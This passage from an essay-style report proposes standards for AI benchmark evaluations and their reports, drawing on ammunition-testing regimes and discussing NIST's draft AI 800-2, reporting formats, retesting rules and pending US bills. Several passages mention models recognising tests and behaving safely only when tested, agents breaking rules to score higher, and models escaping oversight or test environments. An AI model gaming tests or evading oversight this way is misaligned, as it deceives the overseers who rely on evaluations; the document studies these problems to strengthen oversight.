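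Keeping models from recognising a test needs a different approach, since neither secrecy nor a version number makes a test look like real use. Li and colleagues designed EvalDetectBench partly to measure how easily models can identify a particular benchmark as a test. Maintainers could use it to find and rewrite the items most easily recognised as tests, and could publish the benchmark's AUROC with its scores. A value close to 0.5, which is chance level, would be reassuring, but only for the models tested, since newer ones may notice clues that older ones missed.

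Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this to a model trained to behave differently in tests, and it went back to its normal behaviour. Outside laboratories usually can't do this with a hosted model, so a standard that relied on it would require the developer to give them access or run the experiment itself.

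## What an evaluation report must record

Readers can account for a replaced model, a short token budget or a crashed container only if the evaluator recorded it. Ammunition laboratories have detailed rules for recording results. NATO's AEP-97 manual prescribes the number of decimal places, the rounding method, the formula for the standard deviation and the conditions for leaving out a reading. These rules give a laboratory little freedom to make a result look better after the last shot.

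### Rounding and outliers in AEP-97

A laboratory that follows AEP-97 rounds a result once, from the unrounded figure. Suppose an AI model solves 61 of 112 tasks, or 54.46%, which rounds to 54%. If one person rounds it to 54.5% for a table and another then rounds the table's figure for a press release, it becomes 55%. Giving the count as well ("61 of 112") lets readers check the percentage and is more useful than extra decimal places.

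An evaluation report must record which formula it uses for the standard deviation, because two are in common use. One divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of values, n, and the other divides it by n − 1. For five runs of a benchmark, the second gives a figure 12% larger.

AEP-97 lets a laboratory consider excluding a reading only if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, in a set of at least eleven values, and only after the laboratory has looked for a cause. Eleven is also the smallest set in which any reading can be that far out, because an extreme reading inflates the standard deviation too. In a set of n values, the greatest possible distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

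(n − 1) / √n

In a set of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean. With eleven values, the limit is 3.02. Suppose nine shots measure 50,000 psi and a tenth measures 80,000. The mean is 53,000 and the standard deviation is about 9,490, so the tenth shot is 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If it measured 800,000 psi, it would still be 2.85 standard deviations away.

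AI laboratories rarely run a benchmark eleven times, so under this rule they could almost never drop a run just because its score was unusual. They would need to find a fault in the run. They should also look for faults in surprisingly good runs, since a laboratory that investigates only its low scores will push the average up. In the flight-delay experiment, the seven highest scores all came from agents that had broken the rules.

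The outlier rule must not apply to individual pass-or-fail items. If a model solves 5 of 100 tasks, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so each success lies more than four standard deviations above the mean. An evaluator who applied the rule would delete all five successes and report a score of zero. The same would happen at any solve rate below about 10%, and many tests for dangerous abilities need to be accurate in that range.

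The record should also identify the edition of the rules used. One standards catalogue lists the October 2020 edition of NATO's manual, AEP-97, as withdrawn, apparently in March 2023, while another still lists it as active. If a laboratory writes only "tested to AEP-97", readers can't tell which edition it used.

### Failed runs, refusals and retries

An AI run can go wrong in more ways than a shot can, and evaluators have no shared rule for most of them. A standard could adopt these:

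| Event | Effect on the score | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Rerun the task with the same settings | Number, causes and rerun results |
| Timeout while the agent is working | Unsolved | Number and time limit |
| Timeout because the model's service stalled | Rerun, as for an infrastructure failure | Number and length of the stalls |
| Refusal | Unsolved | Number, separately from wrong answers |
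| Retry after a wrong answer | No credit, unless the test allows several attempts | Attempts allowed per task |
| Faulty task | Remove it for every model | Task, fault and date of removal |
| Several complete runs | Average them all | The score of each run |

Infrastructure failures are sometimes hard to tell apart from agent failures. If a container runs out of memory, the agent may have used a wasteful method or the laboratory may have supplied too little memory. A published resource limit separates the two cases, because an agent that exceeds the limit has failed the task and the laboratory is responsible for any crash below it.

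The report should count refusals separately because their meaning depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of how well a model serves customers, it is fair to count a refused task as unsolved, since the customer gets no answer. In a test for a dangerous ability, a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but the model may still have the ability, and an attacker may find a wording that it accepts. If refusals are common in such a test, the developer should repeat it on a version of the model without the safeguards.

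Unrecorded retries can change a score more than most settings do. If a harness allows a second attempt at every failed task, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt will score 75% instead of 50%. Choosing the best of five runs raises the score less, by about 1.7 points on average if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A developer whose model solved 50 of 100 tasks could also raise the score to 55.6% by finding fault with ten of the failed tasks after seeing the results and removing them.

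### Fifty successes and eight crashes

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50, fails 42 and loses eight to infrastructure failures. The score depends on what happens to the eight:

counted as wrong: 50 / 100 = 50%

dropped: 50 / 92 = 54.3%

Two laboratories with identical results could honestly report scores 4.3 points apart, and a reader who saw only the percentages would think one model was better.

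An evaluator who drops the eight tasks assumes the agent would have solved about four of them, the same rate as on the rest. That is reasonable if the crashes were random. If they mostly hit tasks that need a lot of memory, and those tasks are harder, the agent would probably have solved fewer. In Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench, for example, most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit were not on track to solve the task. Without more information, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 58%.

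The best solution is to fix the fault and rerun the eight tasks. If the agent solves three of them, its score is 53%. The laboratory should still report the eight failures and the original results, because a reader may suspect that the agent benefited from a second start.

Unresolved crashes matter more in a risk test. Suppose the action level is 12% and the agent solves 10 of 100 tasks, again with eight crashes. It passes if the laboratory counts the crashes as wrong (10%) or drops them (10.9%). But if the agent could have solved all eight, it would have scored 18%, so the developer must rerun those eight tasks before claiming that the model is below the action level.

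### NIST's draft AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models and is mainly for the technical staff who test them. The voluntary guidance has three sections, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments on which practices are established and which are emerging.

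The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists nine practices in the draft, including number 3.3, "Report Qualified Claims". A qualified claim is limited to what the test can support. For example, "Our agent solved 53 of these 100 bug-fixing tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens each" is qualified because it clearly doesn't cover other work, such as designing a new program, whereas "Our agent can do the work of a software engineer" is unqualified. According to ExecutiveGov, a US government news site, the draft's advice on uncertainty includes standard errors and confidence intervals.

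A claim is easier to qualify if the evaluator set its scope before the test. As the Princeton group explains in its comment, practice 1.1 of the draft asks evaluators to define their objectives, and practice 1.2 asks them to choose benchmarks that meet them. A report that includes the original objective lets readers check whether the final claim goes beyond it. Non-technical readers are the most likely to miss an unstated condition. The Box Commons says that such readers, including insurers and certifiers, increasingly use evaluation results, and that NIST should take account of them.

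NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the international network's guidance in July still referred to the document as a draft. A NIST news list includes the related reports AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but no final AI 800-2. The centre that produced the draft has since changed its name to CAISSI and released another, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain by using it.) A laboratory can follow AI 800-2 now, but it should cite the January draft by date, since the final text may differ.

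### EvalCards and Every Eval Ever

AI 800-2 is advice on good practice, while two research groups have designed formats for the report itself. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that a developer would publish with a model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-readable file format and a public collection of results.

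| Information | EvalCards | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name | Name in a standard form, and the service or software that ran it |
| Evaluator | Named for outside risk assessments | Developer, independent party or contributor of the record |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, video or audio | Best for text, partial for other types |
| Benchmark | Name and the ability it tests | Source and dataset version |
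| Prompting | Without examples or by another method | Prompt template |
| Temperature and token limit | No column | A field for each |
| Metric | Name | Name, type, range and whether lower is better |
| Uncertainty | No column | Standard error, confidence interval and sample size |
| Individual replies | No column | Optional separate file |

EvalCards also has a list of the languages tested, a section for safety results and space for outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want developers to name a team that handles challenges to their claims and to publish that team's deadlines. These features help readers decide whether a model suits a purpose. But the card has no column for the harness version, the number of runs or the exclusions, so a developer would have to put them in the footnotes.

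To try out the card, the researchers used public documents to fill it in for three models. They could not find the metric for any of the 13 benchmark scores that Google had published for Gemini Flash 2.0. The developer of a small Qwen3 model advertised training in 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones it had tested. The researchers had to look up the languages in each benchmark and found 63.

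Every Eval Ever can hold much more technical detail than it requires. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low so that the collection could include old results with missing settings. If an evaluator doesn't know the temperature, they can leave it out, and the record then marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. The collection covers 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats. When each format is weighted equally, 100% of the records contain the model's name, but only 30% contain a sample size and 23% a temperature or token limit.

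A small amount of extra detail can make a confusing score usable. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. One common script counts N in tokens and another counts it in words, so the same total error gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 with the first and 8.79 with the second. A reader who sees both figures labeled only "perplexity" might think the model had become much worse. If the record includes the unit and both lengths, the reader can convert one figure into the other exactly.

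Individual replies can expose faults that no summary would reveal. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On a reasoning benchmark, the official replies from one model, Pythia, were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, the model wrote answers and scored low, but above zero. On another benchmark, the official test and the rerun used different questions because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows.

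### What published results leave out

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EvalCards, measured how much information is missing from published results. It combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked each for a few basic settings. These were the temperature and token limit for ordinary tests, and also the harness, evaluation plan and limits on the run for agents.

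At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. No agent result included a plan or limits, although agent scores depend heavily on the limits. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

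Benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had documentation for about three of the 28 fields (10.7%) on a list that included the benchmark's purpose and known limitations.

Some of this information probably exists in places that the researchers' software could not read, such as the appendix of a company's report, so developers may disclose more than the figure of zero suggests. But publishing a token limit helps buyers little if they have to search several documents to find it.

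Missing settings would matter less if several groups tested each model, because readers could then compare their scores. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had used the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Among all pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% showed such a difference. The threshold ignores chance, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often scores conflict because of the test setup.

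Even the name of a benchmark can be too vague. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which measured the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. A score on the whole benchmark could be quite different.

### Standardising reports before procedures

A standards body could start requiring complete reports before evaluators have agreed on the best prompt, scaffold or token limit. Evaluators could keep their present methods as long as they described them. The reports would also supply the data for a later standard on procedures. At present, 95.6% of results omit the token limit, so nobody can work out how much it affects scores, and therefore what tolerance it needs.

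Industry seems willing to accept common rules for documentation. In a draft on documenting AI models and data, NIST reports strong indications from industry that a standard would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read such documents. The draft's requirements are voluntary, but a company that claims conformity must meet all of them. The same rule would work for evaluation reports.

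Adoption would still be a problem if staff had to fill in the reports by hand. Reuel and colleagues point out that few people have taken up earlier forms and checklists. A harness already has most of the information, so it should generate the record automatically, and the evaluator should add only the objective and the reasons for any exclusions.

Complete reports also don't make scores from different setups comparable, so buyers will still need a common procedure. A more serious objection is that full disclosure can do harm. Publishing private test items lets developers train on them. A transcript in which a model successfully plans an attack could help a criminal repeat it. A scaffold may be a trade secret that took months to build.

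Most of the record is harmless to publish, however, because the model version, harness version, number of runs, exclusions and standard error reveal no test items or dangerous instructions. A business can also publish its general test methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, for example, has sections on the company's prompt templates, its answer-extraction rule and the prompt for one of its graders.

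An evaluator could publish a checksum of any file it keeps confidential and show the file itself to an independent reviewer. The public record should mark such entries as "withheld" and give the reason, because a blank could also mean the evaluator forgot to fill it in. If a developer withholds its scaffold, readers should treat the score as one outsiders can't reproduce.

Even a number can be sensitive. An attacker could use the token budget at which a model first succeeds at a dangerous task to work out how much to spend. A developer could reasonably give that figure only to the reviewer. To prevent abuse, the standard should list the entries that a developer can never withhold, starting with the model version, the number of runs and the exclusions. The case for standardising reports first is therefore strong, provided that the standard requires developers to keep complete records but doesn't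 require them to publish everything.

### A specimen record

The following record continues the 100-task example. In the first of five runs, the agent solved 50 tasks and lost eight to crashes. It solved three of those eight in a rerun. The other four runs had four crashes in total. The model, the benchmark and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Score | 53.0% (265 of 500 attempts) |
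| Objective | Measure bug-fixing ability under the fixed configuration |
| Benchmark | Example-Bench 2.1.3, all 100 tasks, share solved |
| Model | Model X, version of 3 November 2026, on the developer's service |
| Evaluator and dates | Independent laboratory, 10–14 November 2026 |
| Harness and scaffold | Harness 4.2.0 and scaffold 1.8, with checksums |
| Prompt and grader | Prompt 7 and test scripts 2.1.3, exact text and code |
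| Temperature | Nominal 0.7, tolerance ±0.05, actual 0.7 |
| Reasoning effort | "High", average of 410,000 tokens per attempt |
| Token budget | Minimum 2 million per attempt, actual 2 million |
| Memory | Minimum 8 gigabytes, limit 24, actual 8 guaranteed and 24 at most |
| Time limit | Nominal 120 minutes, tolerance +5 and −0, actual 120 |
| Runs | Five planned, five reported: 53, 55, 51, 54 and 52 tasks solved |
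| Infrastructure failures | 12 attempts, each rerun once, five then solved |
| Score without the reruns | 52.0% with failures as wrong, 53.3% with failures dropped |
| Timeouts and refusals | 21 timeouts and three refusals, all counted as unsolved |
| Exclusions | No tasks and no complete runs |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.6 points (n − 1 formula) |
| Standard error | 0.7 points for these tasks, 4.8 points for similar tasks |
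| Withheld | Task texts and transcripts, to keep the items private; open to an independent reviewer |

The laboratory could use this record to claim that Model X solves about 53% of these tasks under these settings. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 55%. For similar tasks outside the benchmark, the interval is about 43% to 63%, so the laboratory could not claim that the model would solve more than half of them.

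## Certified testing, approval marks and legal force

Even when a test record is complete, readers have to trust the laboratory that wrote it and believe that the model on sale is the one it tested. NATO addresses both problems for ammunition by having certified centres test each new cartridge design and by controlling the mark on boxes of approved designs. C.I.P. member states go further and forbid the sale of unapproved ammunition. Either approach could work for AI, but developers change models far more often than manufacturers change cartridges, so an AI scheme would also need rules for when an update requires a new test.

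### How a 5.56 mm cartridge earns the cloverleaf

The Norwegian company Nammo makes a 5.56 mm ball cartridge, the military term for a cartridge with an ordinary bullet. Its product page, *5.56 mm x 45 NATO Ball*, lists a muzzle velocity of more than 930 metres per second and a NATO design number, AC/225-127A, which shows that the design has been through NATO's qualification tests.

Only a member state, not a manufacturer, can submit a cartridge for these NATO tests. The state must first declare the design safe and suitable for its own forces and buy or produce the ammunition.

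The cartridges must come from a lot of at least 100,000, and the tests take a sample of 27,500. The minimum lot size makes it hard to qualify a design with a small batch made with unusual care. The large sample helps to find rare faults. If a lot of 100,000 contains ten faulty rounds, each has a 72.5% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%. A faulty round also has to go through a test that exposes its fault. Measuring its dimensions, for example, would not reveal a weak primer.

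A certified regional centre tests each cartridge design, following the AEP-97 manual. The other NATO members rely on its results, so the centres compare their measurements every year. If the design passes, NATO gives it a number, and the state that submitted it may print the symbol of interchangeability, a cloverleaf, on the outer packs. Each design goes through this process once. If the cartridges come in belts, the links that join them need approval too.

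NATO also has a design mark, a cross in a circle that manufacturers stamp on the base of the cartridge. The two marks are easy to confuse, but a soldier who finds loose cartridges with the design mark cannot tell from it whether the design passed the tests.

AI companies already use phrases that work like the design mark. Any developer can write that it evaluated a model "in line with NIST guidance" without anyone's permission. A certification mark for AI would need an owner who grants it, keeps a public list of the models that have it, and takes action against companies that use it without approval. The mark should also state what it certifies, because many customers would wrongly assume that a mark for following the standard test procedure shows that a model is safe.

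### Production tests, surveillance tests and withdrawal

NATO's qualification tests examine one lot, but the cloverleaf appears on boxes from every later lot of the same design. Those lots may differ if the manufacturer changes a supplier or a machine wears out. NATO therefore has production tests for newly made ammunition and surveillance tests for ammunition in storage, where the powder slowly changes with age. If a design fails these later tests, NATO can withdraw its approval, and the state loses the right to use the cloverleaf.

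Withdrawing approval doesn't remove the symbol from boxes already in depots, so someone has to trace them by lot number. An AI certificate could be an entry in an online register, which the certifier could change within minutes. Customers could have their software check the register before it sends work to a model. But withdrawal would have little effect on a model with downloadable weights, because people who already have a copy can keep using it.

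Copies of one AI model don't vary as cartridges do, so a laboratory needs to test only one of them. But customers might get a different model from the one tested. For example, a developer might submit the full model for testing and then serve customers a compressed version, which stores the weights as less precise numbers and costs less to run. A surveillance test could detect this. The laboratory would open an ordinary customer account, run several hundred test items through it and compare the results with those of the certified version. If the developer doesn't know which account belongs to the laboratory, it can't give that account better service.

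### Voluntary standards, treaties and ratification

| | SAAMI | C.I.P. | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Agreement within the industry and with outside experts | Treaty and national proof laws | Ratification by member states |
| Who tests | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and proof house | Certified regional centre |
| Approval mark | None | Proof house's mark on every box | Cloverleaf on the outer pack |
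| Without approval | Manufacturer may still sell | No sale in member states | A state may still use the ammunition |

SAAMI develops its standards under the rules of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. Those rules require a review of each standard within five years and a balanced voting body, so that ammunition makers can't adopt a standard on their own. A voluntary standard can become binding if a buyer puts it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a manufacturer was careless. An AI evaluation standard could gain force in the same ways. For instance, a government department could buy only models that come with a test report that conforms to the standard.

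The C.I.P. system is based on a treaty. According to the entry for the UK Parliament's *Convention for the Reciprocal Recognition of Proof Marks of Small Arms*, governments signed it on 1 July 1969 and it took effect on 3 July 1971. As the title suggests, each country recognises the others' marks, so a company doesn't have to repeat official tests in every country where it sells. AI developers would have a strong interest in a similar agreement because they usually release a model in many countries at once.

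C.I.P. requires ammunition that passes its type-approval and batch tests to have a certificate of conformity for each calibre and the proof house's inspection mark on each box. *Ammunition Proofing*, part of a guide to small arms by the German research institute BICC, adds that factories test their own production and archive a report for every lot, while proof houses test cartridges at regular intervals. The official tests therefore check the manufacturer's own, which are much more frequent.

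The rules for guns are stricter, because every gun must pass individually. C.I.P. (2014) forbids applying a proof mark until the gun, or its highly stressed parts, have met the requirements. The test consists of a check before firing, the proof firing and an inspection afterwards. According to C.I.P., the inspector begins by looking for markings such as the manufacturer's name, checking that the gun operates safely and measuring its dimensions. An AI laboratory could follow the same order by confirming the model's exact version, running the test items, and then searching the transcripts for cheating and crashes before issuing a certificate.

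The same document treats the barrel's material and wall thickness as major safety factors but leaves both to the manufacturer. This is reasonable because proof firing uses more pressure than normal ammunition, so a weak barrel is likely to show damage. An AI test could add a similar margin by giving the model a larger token budget than customers get. But leaving everything else to the developer would be riskier, because a model, unlike a barrel, might recognise the test and behave safely only while being tested. AI evaluators may therefore need to examine how a model was trained as well as how it performs.

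NATO's standards bind the members that ratify them. Those members also buy the ammunition, so they can enforce a standard by ordering only rounds that meet it. No group of governments has that much influence over AI developers, which earn much of their money from companies and private users.

### Who submits a model, who tests it and who pays

If NATO's rule applied to AI, a government or another large customer, rather than the developer, would submit a model for testing. This would ensure that the tests covered a version someone uses. But it would come too late for tests of dangerous abilities, which ought to happen before release, when the model has no customers. The developer has to submit the model for those tests, so the certifier needs safeguards against a biased choice of version.

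The main safeguard would be a register of submissions, so that a developer couldn't submit many versions and report only the best. The certifier should record every submission before testing starts and publish failures as well as passes. A developer that resubmits a model should have to explain what it changed.

An accreditation body would decide which laboratories may do the tests. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, already sets general requirements, including staff competence, impartiality and record-keeping. These are necessary but not enough, because a laboratory can keep excellent records and still fail to bring out a model's best performance.

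The accreditation body could test for this by giving each laboratory a model with a known ability that appears only with certain prompts or tools. A competent laboratory should find that ability. The body could also hide known cases of cheating among a set of agent transcripts and count how many the laboratory detects. It would need many cases, because a laboratory that finds 18 out of 20 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

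It is less clear whether the testers should be private companies or government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers. That is a good argument for government testing of the most dangerous abilities, which may also involve secret information. It is weaker for ordinary comparisons between models, because hundreds of smaller developers might want those and a single agency would become a bottleneck.

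Letting developers choose and pay their own testers can undermine a private laboratory's independence, because a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. It is safer for developers to pay a fixed fee to the certifier, which then assigns an accredited laboratory. The developer then can't switch laboratories after seeing an unfavorable draft report. The fee could be set higher for developers with more revenue, since testing with a full panel of scaffolds may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a small company might otherwise stay out of the scheme.

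### When a changed model counts as a new design

A cartridge has a fixed list of parts, so it is fairly easy to tell when its design has changed. An AI product consists of a model and the software around it. Its developer may replace the model's weights, or keep them and change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message). The developer may also add tools or adjust safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

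It would be wasteful to repeat every test after every change, and unsafe to repeat none. A standard could match the test to the change:

| Change | Likely effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | Any ability or behaviour may change | Full test |
| Compressed weights | Usually a small loss of ability | Short comparison with the certified version |
| System prompt | Tone, refusals and use of tools may change | Short comparison, including safety items |
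| New tools or a new scaffold | The model may complete tasks it could not do before | All agent and risk tests |
| Larger token budget | Higher success rate on long tasks | Risk tests at the new budget |
| Weaker safeguards | Same ability, but easier to misuse | Misuse tests before release |
| Stronger safeguards | More refusals, some of them unnecessary | Short comparison soon after release |

The last two rows differ in timing because only a repair is urgent. If a developer discovers that criminals are getting around a filter, customers are safer if it repairs the filter today and tests the repair next week. A developer that wants to loosen a filter can wait for the test result, since the stricter filter stays in place until then.

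Short comparisons can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a certified model solves 8% of the tasks in a 400-item test for a dangerous ability, and the action level is 16%. The developer then makes six updates, each of which raises the score by 1.5 points. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 2 points, so each update looks harmless when the laboratory compares it with the one before. After the sixth, the model scores 17%, which is above the action level. The laboratory should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full test. It would be unlikely to miss the total rise of 9 points, which is almost four standard errors.

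The number of retests also determines how many testers the scheme needs. Suppose five developers each release eight new models a year, and a full test takes one team three weeks. Testing all 40 models takes 120 weeks of work, which requires three teams if each works 48 weeks a year. If each developer also changes a prompt, a tool or a safeguard every week, and each of those 260 changes needs a full test, the total rises to 900 weeks, or 19 teams. If most of these changes needed only a two-day comparison, five teams could do the work.

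If the testers can't keep up, either models wait in a queue or the government lets them through. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a rule that would depend on the US centre CAISI (now CAISSI). The rule would have real force only once the centre had the staff and tools to keep pace with every major release.

An unchanged model may still need retesting, because a better scaffold may appear, the test items may leak, or a serious incident may reveal an ability that the tests missed. A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months for risk tests, and the certifier should be able to suspend it sooner. This is the closest equivalent of NATO's surveillance tests, although those are needed because stored ammunition deteriorates, not because the evidence about it goes out of date.

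### AI rules and official standards in late 2026

No country appears to have a system of compulsory AI tests under a common procedure like the C.I.P.'s. In the United States, NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary and still a draft. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which will also be voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

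The European Union has binding rules but leaves the test procedure largely open. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code asks for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test conditions and not caused by a faulty method. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A result is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

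These are the right aims, but the code doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as consistent. One company might accept a difference of 1 point and another a difference of 5, and both could call their evaluations reproducible. A harness standard with tolerances and a method for comparing laboratories would give the EU's AI Office something definite to check.

The code can also require a developer to update its report to the AI Office when a model changes after evaluation, whether through further training, access to new tools or more computing power per answer. The requirement is not limited to changes in the model's weights.

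California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It doesn't prescribe a harness either, and developers may disagree about which modifications are substantial. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A clear definition of a substantial modification would be one of the more useful things for other governments to copy.

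Outside assessment is becoming more common in the AI industry, though it still depends on companies' promises. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It set no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date.

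The accord sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor, and that contract would prove about as much as NATO's design mark does. The six companies will also write their own minimum standards, which may differ. If each auditor checks a company only against that company's own standards, six favourable audits would not show that the companies had done comparable tests.

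### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills that would replace such promises with legal duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and all would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
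| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to C.I.P. type approval, since a developer would need permission to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider it a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Ammunition rules have no equivalent to the test before internal use, because a cartridge does nothing until someone fires it. But an AI model can cause harm inside the company that built it, for example by breaking out of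 a test environment.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the organisations that do the testing. An advantage is that private verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. But without binding federal standards, two verifiers could use different harnesses and reach different conclusions about the same model, and developers might prefer the more lenient one. The bill would depend heavily on whoever accredits the verifiers.

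The treatment of state law has changed quickly. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy. That version would have created a single national system, much as the C.I.P. treaty creates a single system for its members. Under the current bills, a developer might have to pass both a federal test and a stricter California test. A common procedure would reduce the cost, because both governments could use the same test results even if they set different limits.

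None of the bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It has one Republican supporter and is the only one of the three backed by both parties. Most of its measures, including most of the testing rules, would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

### Should a law prescribe the procedure now?

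One reason to act now is that voluntary schemes let companies decide how much outsiders can see. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups made this argument in a September letter to the US Senate. They cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight or broken into computer systems, and asked for compulsory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. The incidents are a strong argument for outside testing, but they don't show that any particular harness is good enough to put into law, and the groups don't propose one in the letter.

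A compulsory procedure would also make results comparable. Developers have little reason to adopt a common test voluntarily if their models look better under their own settings, but each might agree to it if the others had to use it too. Laboratories may hesitate to hire staff and buy computers until they can count on steady demand.

The argument against writing test methods into law is that they change too fast. A law written in May 2026 might have required the latest version of Terminal-Bench, but by August a new version had replaced its time and memory limits. When NIST outlined a draft standard for AI testing in 2025, it chose a general framework over detailed prescriptions because AI systems and their uses vary so much and the methods for testing them are still developing.

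An outdated test procedure could do more harm than none. Developers would learn to do well on the official test, and a company that had passed it could tell a court or a customer that it had done everything necessary. If a model became dangerous only when given more tokens than the official test allowed, its developer would have a valid certificate and little incentive to test further.

These objections apply when the law itself specifies the test procedure, which the C.I.P. avoids. Its 1969 treaty creates the duty to test and a commission that sets the pressure limits and test methods. The commission can revise these without a new treaty, and they have changed since 1969. Its six-month veto period would be slow for AI, but the process is still much faster than passing a law.

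An AI law could similarly require an independent test of the exact model version, a complete record, and a new test after specified changes. It would leave the prompts, budgets, scaffolds and graders to a technical document that a standards body could revise every few months. Legislators could pass such a law now, because those duties don't depend on which benchmark is best. The risk is that the standards body would gain a lot of power over an industry whose experts it needs. SAAMI addresses this risk with a voting body on which producers are a minority. That would be worth copying, as would its public reviews, though reviews of AI standards would have to last weeks instead of months.

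The law should also keep the official procedure from becoming the only test that developers run. For risk decisions, it could make the standard test a minimum and require developers to report any other evidence that a model exceeds the limit. If a developer's own engineers got a score of 30% with a better scaffold, the developer could not rely on an official score of 10%.

Each version of the procedure should expire, perhaps a year after publication, to force the standards body to review it. When a new version appears, laboratories would run both versions on the same few models to show how much of a change in scores comes from the procedure. If the new version isn't ready in time, the old one should stay in force for a few more months, because otherwise developers could release models without any required test.
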